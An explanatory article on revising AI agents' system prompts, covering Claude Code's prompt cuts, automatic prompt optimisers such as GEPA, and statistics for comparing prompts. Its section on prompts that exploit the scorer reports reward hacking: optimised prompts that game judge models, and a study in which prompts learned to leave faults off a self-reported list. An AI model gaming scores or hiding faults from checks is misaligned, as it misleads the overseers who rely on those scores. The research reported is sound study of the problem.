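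Engineers were already investigating complaints about Claude Code, some caused by the bug that erased its reasoning history. As part of this, they ran more ablations of the system prompt, removing lines to measure the effect of each, and used a wider set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

If S(P) is the agent's score with the whole prompt P, the measured effect of line i is

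effect(i) = S(P) − S(P without line i)

A negative effect means the agent does better without the line. The method is thorough but requires many evaluations. Claude Code's system prompt had 169 lines in September 2025 (*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, 2025), so removing each line in turn would have taken 170 rounds of evaluation, including one for the full prompt.

Single-line ablations can also mislead when lines interact. If the shop's prompt stated the 30-day limit twice, deleting either statement would change nothing, so both would look useless, but deleting both would leave the agent without the rule. Similarly, Anthropic says the word limit hurt coding quality in combination with other changes to the prompt, so the limit might have done less damage alone.

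Anthropic doesn't explain how a word limit made the agent worse at programming, but it does say that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes the model smarter on hard problems. A 25-word limit may therefore have kept reasoning out of the history that the agent would have used later.

The first round of tests presumably included too few of the tasks on which the limit did harm. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues the ablations. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and restricts instructions written for one model to that model. Changes that might make the agent less capable also go through a waiting period and a gradual release.

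### Removing most of Claude Code's prompt

Three months later, on 24 July 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger change. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, by staff member Thariq Shihipar, says the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

Shihipar's main explanation is that many rules existed to prevent older models' worst mistakes but were wrong in some situations. The old prompt told the agent to write no code comments by default and to keep any comment to one short line. Older models wrote so many incorrect comments that Anthropic accepted this rule, even though complex code sometimes needs a longer explanation and some users want one. The new prompt tells the agent to match the surrounding code's "comment density, naming, and idiom",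 which leaves the decision to the model.

Rules from different sources also clashed. When Anthropic's staff read transcripts of their own sessions, they found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but resolving the conflict took effort.

Anthropic had also given its agents examples of how to use each tool. Shihipar reports that examples confine the newest models to a narrow range of approaches. In a talk covered by The Decoder, he said the model is "more imaginative than the examples we give it". He recommends designing tools whose inputs make clear how to use them. For instance, a to-do list tool that accepts only the statuses "pending", "in_progress" and "completed" suggests how the agent should use it.

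Anthropic moved some of the missing text, the instructions for code review and for checking finished work, into separate files called skills, which the agent opens when it needs them. It also deleted instructions that appeared in both the system prompt and the tool descriptions, a repetition that older models sometimes needed. An agent that reviews code may still read a good deal of guidance, so the 80% figure overstates the reduction in what it reads on some tasks.

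"No measurable loss" leaves room for a loss that the evaluations missed. Anthropic published neither the scores nor the number of tasks, and in April its evaluations at first missed the harm from the word limit. Coding evaluations may also contain few of the rare accidents, such as deleted files, that some of the old rules guarded against. The result is still plausible because it agrees with studies in which long instruction files hardly changed how often coding agents succeeded. The claim about examples has less support because Anthropic doesn't separately report the effect of removing them.

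Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's system prompt, but outsiders can capture it from the running program. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* reports that the version for Opus 4.8 shrank from 2,686 words to 830, a cut of 69%. With the memory feature switched off, it was 514 words, 81% below the original figure, though part of that difference comes from the missing memory instructions. Smaller or older models, such as Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, still received a longer prompt of 2,094 words, which included the rule against comments.

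They have also added text for new models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, Claude Code's standard prompt includes an extra instruction about delegation when it runs on Opus 5. This model starts subagents, which are additional agents that work on parts of a task, more readily than earlier models did, and subagents can multiply the cost of a small job.

### Why prompts accumulate patches

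Many of the rules in a system prompt reflect something a model used to do. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, compares system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did what they forbid.

OpenAI's Codex instructions for GPT-5.5, which Willison quoted in April 2026, told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the problem to a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors about creatures while training models to adopt this personality. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to responses that didn't use the personality.

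OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Adding a line to the prompt was a quick way to suppress the habit in the nearly finished model. A later model trained without the faulty reward may not need the line, but somebody has to remember why it was added before they can safely delete it.

A prompt can need further revision after a fix. In July 2025, users who asked xAI's chatbot Grok 4 for its surname could get the answer "MechaHitler", because it searched the web and found a meme about itself. Willison records that xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, and later extended it with the words "even when asked".

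Prompts tend to grow because adding a rule fixes a failure that somebody has just seen, while deleting one might bring back an old failure and has a benefit that is hard to notice. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) cites research that found developers mostly change instruction files for coding agents through frequent, small additions. Dingler calls the result "prompt debt", which includes phrases whose purpose nobody remembers and rules that suit only one version of a model. An unedited prompt can also go out of date when the model changes. Dingler cites a study in which GPT-4's accuracy on one fixed task fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions.

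Anthropic revised the formatting rules in its chat assistant's prompt when the model changed. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The older one strongly discouraged bullet points without giving a general reason. Breunig thinks this partly explains why Fable 5 crammed list-like points into dense paragraphs. The newer prompt allows lists where they add clarity and rules out formatting in friendly or emotional conversations because it would make them feel formal. That reason gives the model a better basis for judging cases the rule doesn't mention.

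In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic also tells the model to avoid the words "honestly" and "genuinely". Breunig calls this instruction a "hot fix" for a habit that training had not removed. Anthropic had removed rules against some of these words from earlier Claude prompts and later restored them. It also cut a detailed scale of how many searches to run to a single sentence, but expanded its definition of sensitive financial details.

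A rule that helps one model can hinder another from the same company. Anthropic advises developers to delete instructions such as "include a final verification step" for Opus 5, which checks its work anyway and wastes tokens if told to do so again. For long tasks on Fable 5, however, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends asking explicitly for regular checks, preferably by separate subagents. Anthropic also encourages frequent use of subagents on Fable 5 but recommends limits on Opus 5. Its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* suggests spelling out when that model should start several subagents at once.

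Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now links to nine guides for particular models or pairs of models. It tells developers to treat a technique measured on one model as unproven on another until they test it. OpenAI likewise advised developers moving to GPT-5.5 to start afresh with the smallest prompt that does the job, according to a guide Willison quotes. Starting afresh isn't always necessary, since Anthropic says that Opus 5 works well with prompts written for Opus 4.8.

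When the shop changes to a new model, its developer should keep the 30-day limit in the prompt, because no model could guess it. The sentence about counting from the delivery date may no longer be needed, since a better model might read the two dates correctly without help. If the developer has saved the blender request, they can check in a few runs whether the agent still needs that sentence. Saving each failure beside the rule it led to would make later deletions much easier to test.

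## Revising a prompt by automatic search

A program can carry out most of the manual cycle. It runs the agent on practice tasks, has a language model rewrite the prompt, and keeps the rewrites that score better. Researchers call this prompt optimisation and have published many methods for it, but few companies use them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 53 deployed agents and found that only 9% had prompts from an optimiser. People wrote the prompts for 79%, often with a model's help.

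### The search as a mathematical problem

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, state the problem in a general form. For an agent with one prompt P, it comes down to

P* = argmax_P E[μ(A(x, P), m)], using at most B runs

Here x is a task, A(x, P) is what the agent does on it, and m is the information used to score the result, such as the right answer. The scoring function μ returns a number from 0 to 1. E is the average over all the tasks the agent might meet, and argmax gives the prompt that makes this average highest. For the shop's agent, x is a customer's request and m is the correct outcome. The score is 1 if the agent refunds or refuses correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

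Nobody can calculate that average, because it includes future requests. The search relies on an estimate from n saved tasks:

S(P) = (1/n) Σᵢ μ(A(xᵢ, P), mᵢ)

The only way to find S(P) for a new prompt is to run the agent with it. Each run takes time and money, hence the limit B.

Developers train a model's weights with gradients, which show how much the score would change if each weight rose slightly. A word can't be changed by a small amount, such as 1% of the way from "sent" to "delivered". Soft prompts consist of numbers, so they avoid this problem, but people can't read them, and adjusting them requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell closed models don't give. An agent's score also depends on tools, databases and random draws of tokens, and gradients don't pass through any of these in the ordinary way. Some methods use gradients to choose which tokens in a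 prompt to swap, but Biddulph and Carroll (2026) note in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* that the resulting prompts can be effective but illegible.

Trying every prompt is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ different prompts of 50 tokens. An optimiser therefore needs to propose edits that have a fair chance of helping, and since 2022 most have used a language model to do this.

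### From Automatic Prompt Engineer to MIPRO

Automatic Prompt Engineer generated a batch of candidate instructions, tested them and kept the best. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* that the method's instructions matched or beat those written by human annotators on all 24 tasks in one collection and 17 of 21 in another.

OPRO made the search cumulative by having the model read earlier prompts and their scores at each step before writing new ones. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, reported that OPRO's best prompts beat human-designed ones by up to 8% on GSM8K and by up to 50% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. But the scores show only which prompts did well, so the model has to infer the reasons.

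DSPy is a framework for building programs that call a language model several times. Each call needs its own prompt, but often only the final output gets a score. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, an optimiser for such programs that searches over instructions and demonstrations together. It collects candidates of both kinds, tests some combinations, and uses the results to predict which others are worth testing. MIPROv2, the version that Agrawal and colleagues used, proposed 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations for each prompt. That gives 324 combinations for one prompt and about 105,000 for a program with two, so prediction saves a great deal of testing. MIPRO beat the optimisers it was compared with on five of seven programs, by up to 13% in accuracy.

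Other optimisers, such as TextGrad, have a model criticise the output and treat the criticism as a "textual gradient". Unlike a real gradient, a written criticism can be wrong and still lead to a better score. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a case in which the optimiser added incorrect instructions to a prompt for logic puzzles and accuracy rose.

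### How GEPA works

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) combines written diagnosis with a pool of competing prompts. It needs a set of practice tasks, which the rewriting model may read, and a set of validation tasks, which it may not. The pool starts with one prompt, and the program repeats these steps:

1. Choose a prompt from the pool.
2. Run the agent with it on a few practice tasks, usually three. The scorer returns a number for each run and, where possible, an explanation in words.
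3. Have a model read the prompt, the trajectories, the scores and the explanations, diagnose what went wrong, and write a new prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same practice tasks, and discard it unless the average score rises.
5. If it does rise, run the new prompt on every validation task, record each score, and add the prompt to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation average.

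The word "Pareto" refers to the first step. GEPA keeps as a candidate every prompt that has the best score on at least one validation task, unless another prompt makes it redundant. It then picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which that prompt leads or ties. The simpler rule of always picking the prompt with the best overall score could use up the search's whole budget on small variations of one idea.

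Suppose the shop's developer uses the 20 saved requests for validation and collects others for practice. The pool contains the original prompt, which gets 17 right, and the version that counts from the delivery date, which gets 18 right. Only the newer prompt gets the blender refund right and only the original gets the lost parcel right, so both remain eligible for selection. The original is best or tied for best on 18 requests and the newer one on 19, so GEPA picks between them with almost equal probability.

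Say it picks the newer prompt. The agent handles three practice requests and gets two right. In the third, another parcel has gone missing, and the agent refuses a refund because the record has no delivery date. The scorer returns 0 with the explanation "The parcel was lost, so the customer should have received a refund." The rewriting model attributes the refusal to the missing date and adds a sentence to the prompt: "If a parcel was lost, refund the order even if the record has no delivery date."

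With this prompt the agent gets all three practice requests right, so GEPA tests the prompt on the validation set. It scores 19 out of 20, and GEPA adds it to the pool. The iteration has used 26 runs, 20 of them for validation. If the edit had failed on the practice requests, GEPA would have dropped it after six runs.

If an agent has several prompts, the search edits them one at a time, in rotation. An optional step called Merge combines prompts from two branches of the search if each branch has improved a different part of the system.

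### GEPA compared with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA against GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more likely. They applied both methods to Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The benchmarks covered answering questions that need several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), following precise instructions (IFBench), finding evidence for claims (HoVer), handling requests without leaking private details (PUPA), and solving math problems (AIME 2025 and LiveBench-Math).

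| Benchmark | Starting prompt | GRPO, 24,000 runs | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Runs GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
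| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on five of the six benchmarks with far fewer runs, though its lead on LiveBench-Math was less than a point. Its biggest gains came where the system had to write search queries. The starting prompt for one query-writing step was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA rewrote it to explain that the first search usually finds only part of the answer and that the next query should target what is missing. GRPO won on AIME, perhaps because skill at competition mathematics is harder to put into words than a rule like that.

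The comparison probably favors GEPA somewhat. Agrawal and colleagues note that other researchers often give GRPO hundreds of thousands of runs, and longer or better-tuned training might have raised its score. The evidence that GEPA learns more from each run is much stronger than the evidence that it reaches a higher final score.

On OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 58.7. GEPA's prompts contained only instructions, without the demonstrations that MIPROv2 adds, and were up to 9.2 times shorter. The GEPA searches on this model cost $86 in total. In a separate test with Qwen3 8B on four of the benchmarks, the Pareto rule gained 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always editing the best prompt.

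### Results on agents

Most of those benchmarks used programs with a fixed order of steps, or a single call to the model. Work from 2026 tests optimisers on agents that choose their own actions, and the results vary widely.

Agents that start badly gain the most from automatic revision. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026), it raised one agent's average success on five tasks from 65.5% to 79.2% and another's from 29.3% to 49.0%. On the hardest task, success rose from 8.3% to as much as 72.5%, depending on how the researchers set up the search. Some of these figures are the best of several set-ups, so a developer who ran one search should expect less.

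*GEPA-Curator* (2026) extends GEPA by selecting which tasks to practise on and retrieving earlier successes. With Claude Opus 5 as the rewriting model, it beat plain GEPA by 15.9% on AppWorld's main test set and by 2.6% on ALFWorld, but matched it on *τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark.

Customer service was also difficult in *Simplicity is Enough* (2026), which compared GEPA with ReAPO, an optimiser that is itself a ReAct agent, on five business tasks. Neither optimiser improved on the existing prompt's score of about 75.5% for sorting support requests. Edits to the routing prompt kept disrupting the agent's tool calls, so both optimisers went back to the original. ReAPO did better than GEPA on three of the other four tasks.

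When a prompt is already good, automatic search may improve it only slightly and make it much longer. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) used GEPA to revise the prompt of a model that reviews an agent's tool calls. One accuracy measure rose from 91.0% to 92.5% and another from 87.6% to 90.4%, while the prompt grew from 358 to 1,599 tokens.

The least favourable results come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*. They ran six optimisers, including Automatic Prompt Engineer and OPRO but not GEPA, three times on each of four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the 72 prompts produced, 49% scored below a plain zero-shot prompt. But on one task all six optimisers helped, and the best raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. That task required Haiku to grade against a rubric and give the grades in a structured data format. Haiku could produce this format but normally wrote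 prose, so the optimisers had a specific behaviour to correct. On the other three tasks, which accepted ordinary prose, the best average gain was 1.1 points.

These were not agent tasks, and each optimiser had only 20 training questions. But the explanation fits the agent results too, since a search can help only if the model can do something useful that its current prompt doesn't bring out. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing for this before paying for a search, by writing 10 to 20 varied prompts, trying them on 20 questions, and continuing only if the best gains more than 2 points. The test costs about $5, but with so few questions a prompt could easily pass by luck.

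### Prompts fitted to the practice tasks

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, applied GEPA to an agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer's score depended on the quality of its citations. The agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 rewrote its prompts. The researchers used 24 questions for practice, 24 for validation, and 500 held-out tasks for the final test. No topic appeared in more than one set.

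In the first search, the average score rose by 0.202 on the validation tasks but by only 0.079 on the held-out tasks, from 0.702 to 0.781. Two repeat searches gained 0.130 and 0.112 on held-out tasks. The improvement was therefore real, but reporting the first search's validation gain would have overstated it by a factor of about 2.6.

Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of practice questions with their answers. GEPA's published instruction to the rewriting model encourages this with a request for "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task". The copied answers had no clear benefit, since the new prompt gained 0.090 on the 24 practice questions, about as much as on unfamiliar topics. The answers also can't explain the inflated validation score, because the validation questions covered other topics. The score was more likely inflated because GEPA picked the best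 of seven prompts using only 24 noisy scores. The same kind of luck affects much larger comparisons. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) reports an experiment in which the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points on the group of comments that the model classified least accurately, less than the average of 2.7 that chance alone would have produced.

When an optimiser fits a prompt to the practice tasks, the prompt often grows long. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line jobs. The system prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 and included lessons for five named tasks, with exact file paths and error messages. In *SAGE* (2026), the optimiser kept adding rules for telling cases apart in a financial task until the prompt reached about 12,000 tokens, and the prompt did poorly on new examples. On AppWorld, where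 the same optimiser could trace the errors to a specific cause, it found prompts of about 1,500 tokens.

Even general advice can fail to help on new problems. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an optimiser added mathematical tips to a prompt for AIME problems. Accuracy on the practice problems rose from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy was 50.2%, slightly below the original prompt's 51.1%. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) analysed 2,095 automatic revisions and found that adding reminders such as "make sure to" was associated with a loss of about 10 points on arithmetic problems. The models already solved 97% of these problems, so they had little to gain. The loss was also concentrated in one of two datasets. The reminders may not have caused it, since optimisers may add them mainly to prompts that are already failing.

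### Prompts that exploit the scorer

An optimiser raises whatever the scorer measures. If the shop scored its agent by having a model rate how satisfied each customer would be with the reply, the search would probably arrive at the instruction "Apologise and issue a refund", because customers like refunds. The score would rise, but the shop would lose money on every late request.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a milder case. A judge model that graded an agent's explanations heavily weighted certain technical terms. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed passage full of those terms. The scores went up, though the passage added nothing to the explanations. On Terminal-Bench, one of GEPA's lessons similarly listed phrases that the checking program looked for in the output.

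Biddulph and Carroll studied this problem with three deliberately flawed scorers. One rewarded the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question whenever the question contained a hint towards it. Another rewarded agreement with delusional ideas, but only when the user seemed to trust AI. The third marked chains of linked words after reading the model's own list of possible faults, so a model could score higher by leaving faults off the list. The researchers used GEPA to optimise prompts for Qwen3-30B-A3B on each flawed score, and also measured what they really wanted, such as correct answers.

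The flawed scores generally rose while the true ones fell. But the prompts usually described the trick in plain language, so a person or a monitoring model could find it. Deleting those passages reduced the bad behaviour and raised the true score, while keeping some of the legitimate improvement. Models that learned the same tricks through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning, and tricks stored in a model's weights can't be removed by deleting text.

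This is an advantage of revising prompts, but the experiment made the tricks easier to find than they might be in practice. In most of the searches, the researchers told the rewriting model to look for ways to exploit the scorer, because it otherwise tended not to suggest them. The model that cleaned the prompts was also told which trick to remove. And a prompt might not mention bad behaviour that the agent shows without being told, since adding it to the prompt would not raise the score.

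A change of wording can also have effects that are hard to predict from reading it. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's scoring so that it searched for harmless-seeming additions to the prompt that made GPT-5 Mini fail. Adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut the model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

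### Prompts that do not carry over to another model

Agrawal and colleagues were optimistic about moving prompts between models. Prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Later results are less encouraging:

- Marchenko and Somov took four prompts that had significantly improved Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on its weakest group and ran them on two other models. None of the gains held, and two of the prompts made at least one of the new models significantly worse.
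- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimised prompts between models on a test of logical inference, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%.
- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried 49 such transfers on chess puzzles. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.
- In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a GEPA prompt developed on DeepSeek-V3.2 worked best on that model. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a hand-written prompt beat it on both benchmarks.

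The difference probably depends on what the optimiser has put in the prompt. GPT-4.1 Mini gained most on HotpotQA, where GEPA's prompt described how the search system worked, which is the same for every model. A prompt for classifying comments has fewer such facts to include, so an optimiser may mostly correct one model's tendency to be too strict or too lenient, and another model may have the opposite tendency.

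### What the search needs

A person reading a transcript can often see that an agent has gone wrong without having defined success in advance, but an optimiser needs a scorer that can mark thousands of runs unaided. The scorer is often the hardest part to build. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge model agreed with human labels on 80% of the small set of cases its developers had tuned it on, but on only 51.9% of the full set. A search using that judge would have relied on wrong verdicts almost as often as correct ones.

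Explanations from the scorer also seem to help. Lumer and colleagues compared a scorer that reported separately on links, relevance and factual support with one that returned a single number. Prompts revised using the detailed reports gained 0.075 on held-out tasks, while those revised using the single number lost 0.021. Each result averages only two searches, but a model can plausibly fix a broken link more easily if the feedback mentions it.

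They also tested whether a person could have skipped the search. They removed the copied answers from the winning prompt and kept its general rules, such as giving each claim its own citation. This version recovered 57% of the gain, though that figure is very uncertain because there were only 100 test tasks. They call this version a hand-written baseline, but its rules came from GEPA, so the test doesn't show that a person would have thought of them.

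The shop is better placed than most businesses to use an optimiser, because a program can check the database to see whether the agent issued the right refund, though it can't check so easily whether a refusal was polite. Someone also has to decide the correct outcome for each saved request. The written policy doesn't mention lost parcels, and GEPA could add a rule about them only because the developer had already marked customers with lost parcels as entitled to a refund.

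## How to tell whether one prompt is better than another

The shop agent's rise from 17 to 18 out of 20 is very weak evidence that the sentence about delivery dates helped. To compare two prompts, the developer needs to know how much the score varies when the prompt stays the same, and needs enough runs to distinguish the effect of the wording from that variation.

### Why scores vary when the prompt stays the same

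Some of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. Another 20 requests might include more lost parcels and give a lower score. A sample is also less informative than its size suggests when its tasks are related, since ten requests about cracked kettles reveal less about a prompt than ten requests about different problems. One reading test has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that allowing for this grouping tripled the margin of error.

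The model's random choice of tokens also changes the score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on 500 programming tasks, repeating each set-up ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up.

Half of these set-ups used a temperature of zero. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token, and at zero it should always pick the most probable one. The scores still varied, because tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which token is most probable. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and failed the task, while the second searched a whole directory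 and solved it.

A model given the same prompt twice may word its answers differently, but often this doesn't change whether they are right. *RCCM* (2026) collected 960 answers again at temperature zero. Only 230 had the same text as before, but 882 were marked the same, right or wrong. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being tested and can make the score depend more on which questions the tester happened to choose.

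The third source of variation is the environment. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point difference in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Terminal-Bench's makers later recalibrated its time, processor and memory limits, which reduced the number of timeouts. A provider can also change its service between two tests. If the shop's developer tests one prompt on Monday and the other on Friday, a change on Wednesday will look like an effect of the wording. Alternating between the prompts within the same few hours mostly avoids this.

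### Three ways to count success

If an agent attempts each task several times, there are three common ways to summarise the results. Let p be the probability that it succeeds on a particular task in one try.

| Measure | Value for one task | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, or pass@1 | p | How often does the agent succeed at the first try? |
| At least one success in k tries, or pass@k | 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ | Can the agent solve the task if it may retry? |
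| Success in all k tries, or pass^k | pᵏ | Does the agent succeed every time? |

The benchmark score is the average of these values over the tasks. Nobody knows p exactly, so Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the last two measures from m runs, of which c succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. With 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 2, pass@2 is 1 − 1/45, or 98%, and pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%.

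Two prompts with the same average success rate can differ in consistency. Suppose that with prompt A the shop's agent has an 80% chance of handling any request correctly, while with prompt B it always gets the same 80% of requests right and the other 20% wrong. If the agent tries each request five times, prompt A gives at least one success on 99.97% of requests but five successes on only 33%. For prompt B, both figures are 80%.

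Prompt A would be better for a programming agent that can run tests and keep whichever attempt passes. The shop can't take back a refund and try again, so pass@k is the wrong measure for it. Both prompts have the same average success rate, but B's failures are predictable, so the developer could find out which requests cause them and send those to a person.

The gap between these measures is large even for current models. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but only 17.6% in all 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success (58.3%) but second on success in all 20 runs (46.9%). The ranking of two prompts could also depend on the measure, so the developer should choose the measure before looking at the results.

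### A lead of four tasks in 50

Suppose the agent solves 30 of 50 tasks with prompt A and 34 of another 50 with prompt B. The scores are 60% and 68%, a difference of 8 points. If every run is independent of the others, the standard error of that difference, which measures how much it would typically vary between repeated experiments, is

SE = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 50) ≈ 0.096

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, from about −11 to +27 points. Intervals computed this way contain the true difference in about 95% of experiments. So prompt B might be much better than A or clearly worse.

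Even this interval is probably too narrow. The factor 1.96 assumes that the difference follows a bell curve, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that this approximation is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points.

Scores often look more precise than they are. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes its author's evaluation tool, which reported results to three decimal places even though the experiment had no repeated runs to show how stable they were.

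### The best of twenty equal prompts

Now suppose a developer writes 20 prompts, tries each on 50 tasks and keeps the best. In truth all 20 are equally good, with a success rate of 60%. One prompt's score has a standard deviation of √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50), or 6.9 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will score about

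60 + 1.87 × 6.9 ≈ 73%

The developer would report a gain of 13 points when the real gain is zero. There is also a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 prompts will solve 34 or more tasks, the score that made prompt B look promising.

The more prompts a developer tries, the larger this error becomes. The best of 5 equal prompts would score about 68%, and the best of 100 about 77%. To interpret the winning score, a reader needs to know how many prompts the developer tried. The calculation assumes the 20 scores are independent. If all the prompts run on the same 50 tasks, an easy set raises every score, and the winner's lead is smaller. If differences in difficulty accounted for half the variance, the best prompt would score about 69% on average.

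Testing the winner on held-out tasks fixes the problem. On 50 new tasks, its expected score is 60% again, because the luck that made it the winner doesn't carry over. But each set of held-out tasks works only once. If the developer tests 20 prompts on them and picks the best, they have become practice tasks, and the best score is again partly luck.

Hu and Tang (2026) measured this effect on real prompts in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In their main experiment, a small model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. They then tested the final instructions on 600 held-out questions. When the fixed set had 16 questions, the model's final score on it was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy, depending on the model and task. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

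The same thing happened with GEPA. With 16 validation questions, the reported gain on sorting questions by type was 38.8 points, but the held-out gain was 19.2. On sorting bank customers' messages, the reported gain was 18.8 points and the held-out gain was 1.2. Using more validation questions made the reported gains much more accurate but didn't lead GEPA to better prompts. A small validation set may therefore be enough for finding a prompt, provided nobody uses its score as the result.

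Giving an optimiser the test questions makes the score even less reliable. In an experiment from *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), an optimiser raised a legal classifier's score from 44 to 47 out of 64 when the test questions were held out, and to 61 when it received those questions as feedback.

### Telling 57% from 60%

Small differences take a surprising number of runs to detect. Anthropic withdrew Claude Code's word limit over a 3% drop, so a difference of 3 points is large enough to matter. Suppose prompt A truly succeeds 57% of the time and prompt B 60%. By the usual standards, a test should have at most a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of runs for each prompt is then

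n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.57 × 0.43 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard and the 0.84 from the 80% standard. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs.

The formula assumes that each run uses a new task, drawn at random from the tasks the agent will be given. Running 50 tasks 84 times each also gives 4,200 runs, but if those 50 tasks happen to suit prompt B, repeating them won't remove that advantage. The developer would learn precisely how the prompts compare on those 50 tasks, but much less about how they compare on others.

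### Running both prompts on the same tasks

An agent usually does well or badly on many of the same tasks whichever of two prompts it is given. If a developer runs both prompts on the same tasks and compares the results task by task, differences in difficulty mostly cancel out.

Suppose prompts A and B had both run on the same 50 tasks, with these results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
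| A succeeds | 28 | 2 |
| A fails | 6 | 14 |

The totals are still 30 and 34, but only the eight tasks where the results differ help distinguish the prompts. If q is the share of tasks where the results differ and d is the difference in success rates, the standard error is √((q − d²) / n). Here q is 0.16 and d is 0.08, which gives an interval of about −3 to +19 points. This is much narrower than before but still includes zero.

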